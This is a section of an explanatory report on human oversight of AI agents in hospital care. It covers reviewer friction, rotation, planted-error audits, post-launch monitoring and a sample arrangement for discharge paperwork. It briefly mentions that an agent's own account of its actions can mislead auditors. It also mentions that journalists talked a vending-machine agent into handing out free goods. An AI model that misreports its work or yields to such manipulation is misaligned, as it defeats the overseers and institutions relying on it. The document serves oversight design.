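Steering an agent can be divided into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets hard limits, such as which folders the agent may open or how much computing time it may use. Guidance shapes the work within those limits, for example by breaking a task into smaller steps or supplying part of the solution. The distinction is useful in practice because an agent can misread guidance but can't open a restricted folder as long as the permissions hold.

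Passi and Singh want transparency for monitoring to be "actionable, not exhaustive." Most agents display whatever is easy to show, such as a scrolling log of tool calls. A pharmacist would get more from a one-line note that the agent found two different doses in the record and chose the newer one.

Auditors need records that come from the system itself, because an agent's own account can mislead. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing that account with the raw log of the agent's actions, which would reveal some of the discrepancies.

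Passi and Singh also want the institution to have a right to the records it needs after an incident, and to let an independent reviewer examine them. A hospital would have to write this into the purchase contract, because a vendor has little reason to agree once something has gone wrong.

### Friction, rotation and unaided practice

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen ways to keep reviewers alert and skilled. Most come from research on older technology, and the paper doesn't test any of them on people who oversee agents.

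Some arrangements deliberately add friction. For instance, reviewers might have to answer the question "What evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval. A doctor who has to answer may notice that they haven't looked for any, but after many such prompts they may also have a stock answer ready. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, so an institution that adds friction should expect complaints and attempts to get round it.

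Rotation moves reviewers between tasks, or between working with and without the AI. This should reduce fatigue, but the Polish colonoscopy results give some reason to doubt that alternating days with and without AI preserves skill. A randomised trial of rotation would be valuable.

Regular practice without AI has a clearer purpose, because it keeps people able to do the work when the AI is unavailable. It should also help them judge the AI's output, though no trial described here has tested this in people who review agents' work.

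An institution can measure review more directly by planting known errors in the agent's output. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 36% and 81%, so a hospital would need several months of results to see a trend. Researchers have used planted errors to study physicians, but there is little evidence yet on whether routine planting makes hospital care safer.

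Review times are a warning sign that is easier to track. If doctors used to spend 90 seconds on each summary and now spend 15, while the summaries are as complicated as before, they have probably stopped reading closely. Two of the proposed measures are new: whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style becomes easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

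Mitchell and colleagues point out that all of this is also workplace surveillance. A manager could use the timings to discipline staff, and a doctor who knows that slow reviews look good can leave the page open while doing something else. They recommend removing output targets for reviewers and assigning reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

### What happens after launch

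Hospitals often involve clinicians much more before an AI tool goes live than afterwards. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after launch.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" once the software is running goes further than the finding supports. A study may end at launch, or its authors may not have thought the monitoring worth describing. Still, it is a bad sign that none of the 12 studies describes monitoring after launch, because a hospital that wanted to copy one of these projects would find no account of how to keep it safe.

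Monitoring matters even if nobody changes the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a change in the patients, the equipment or the hospital's coding system can alter performance. For example, a new laboratory machine that reports results in different units could be enough to alter it.

Good results at one site may not carry over to another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After the company improved the system, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The journalists enjoyed talking the machine into giving them free things, so they tested it differently than ordinary customers would. A hospital's patients and staff may also expose faults that never appeared where the vendor tested the agent.

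Researchers largely agree that hospitals should monitor AI. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* argues that hospitals now need evidence on how to do it, such as which measurements should trigger action and how to check accuracy when the right answer is not known until months later. Without an agreed trigger, a hospital can record how often staff override the AI for years without deciding whether a rate such as 30% is too high.

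*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool that searches patient records and lets clinicians write reusable tasks for it. Clinicians created 752 tasks, which staff ran 15,322 times. Only two of the tasks completed the central review needed for use across the health system. The software logs every run with its answer, citations and any feedback, so staff can check samples, repeat old tasks after a model change, and find everyone affected by a fault.

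The principle is that more widely used tasks should get closer review, so a task that one doctor uses on their own patients gets light checks and one for thousands of staff gets close checks. This saves reviewers' attention, but a lightly checked task can still harm that doctor's patients. The report covers only 29 days of use after the system-wide launch, so it shows that this kind of logging is feasible but not that it prevents harm.

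### An arrangement for one hospital

Suppose a hospital discharges 80 patients a day and wants an agent to prepare the paperwork: a list of medicines, a letter to the family doctor and requests for follow-up appointments. The arrangement here combines several of the methods above. Nobody has tested the combination, and the numbers are illustrative.

The agent may read records and write drafts. It has no permission to issue a prescription, send a letter or edit the allergy list. It can send appointment requests by itself, because a clerk can easily correct a wrong one.

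| Who | What they see | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward doctor | The patient's record, then the agent's medicine list and letter | Before discharge | This patient's prescription and letter |
| Pharmacist | Every change from the medicines the patient took at home, with its source | Before the pharmacy releases the drugs | This prescription, or the agent on that ward |
| Nurse and patient | The final list in plain language | Before the patient leaves | The discharge, until someone resolves the question |
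| Auditor from another ward | 40 random discharges and all complaints | Every week | The agent on any ward |
| The agent's named owner, a senior doctor | Audit results, overrides and planned updates | Every week and before each update | The agent throughout the hospital |

Because a mistake with blood thinners, insulin or opioids could kill a patient, the doctor records whether to continue, change or stop each of these drugs before the software shows the agent's list. If the doctor's decision differs from the list, the doctor has to resolve the difference. For other drugs, the doctor sees the agent's list straight away.

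This arrangement includes the patient because they may know something that isn't in the record. A man who stopped taking his blood pressure tablets in March can say so when the nurse reads out the list. Checking the agent's sources would not reveal that he had stopped.

Anyone who can stop the agent may do so without asking a manager. If a wrong high-risk drug reaches a patient, the agent stops on that ward until the owner has found the cause. While it is stopped, staff write the paperwork by hand, so each ward practises by working without it one day a month.

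The log records the agent's version, the documents it opened, its draft, the doctor's earlier decision, every change and the reason for it, and who approved the result and when. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends similar records so that someone can reconstruct what happened, rather than to have clinicians write defensively. If the hospital learns that one version misread kidney results, it can identify the affected patients and call them. Staff can report a problem from the same screen, and the report goes to a named owner. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* stresses that clinicians should know who receives their concerns.

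Each month, the owner also adds 20 fictional patients with a planted error to the pharmacists' queue. The hospital uses the results and review times to adjust workloads and the screen. It agrees in writing not to use them to discipline the pharmacists.

Before an update goes live, the agent redoes 300 past discharges for which pharmacists have already established the right medicines. Even if it makes no serious errors on these, its true serious error rate could be as high as about 1%, or more than five patients a week. The update therefore starts on two wards, and the auditor checks more of their discharges than usual for the first month.

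The pharmacists' part takes the most time. At four minutes per patient, they need more than five hours a day, including weekends. If the hospital can't provide those hours, it should use the agent on fewer wards, because pharmacists with one minute per patient would mostly be signing off without properly checking.
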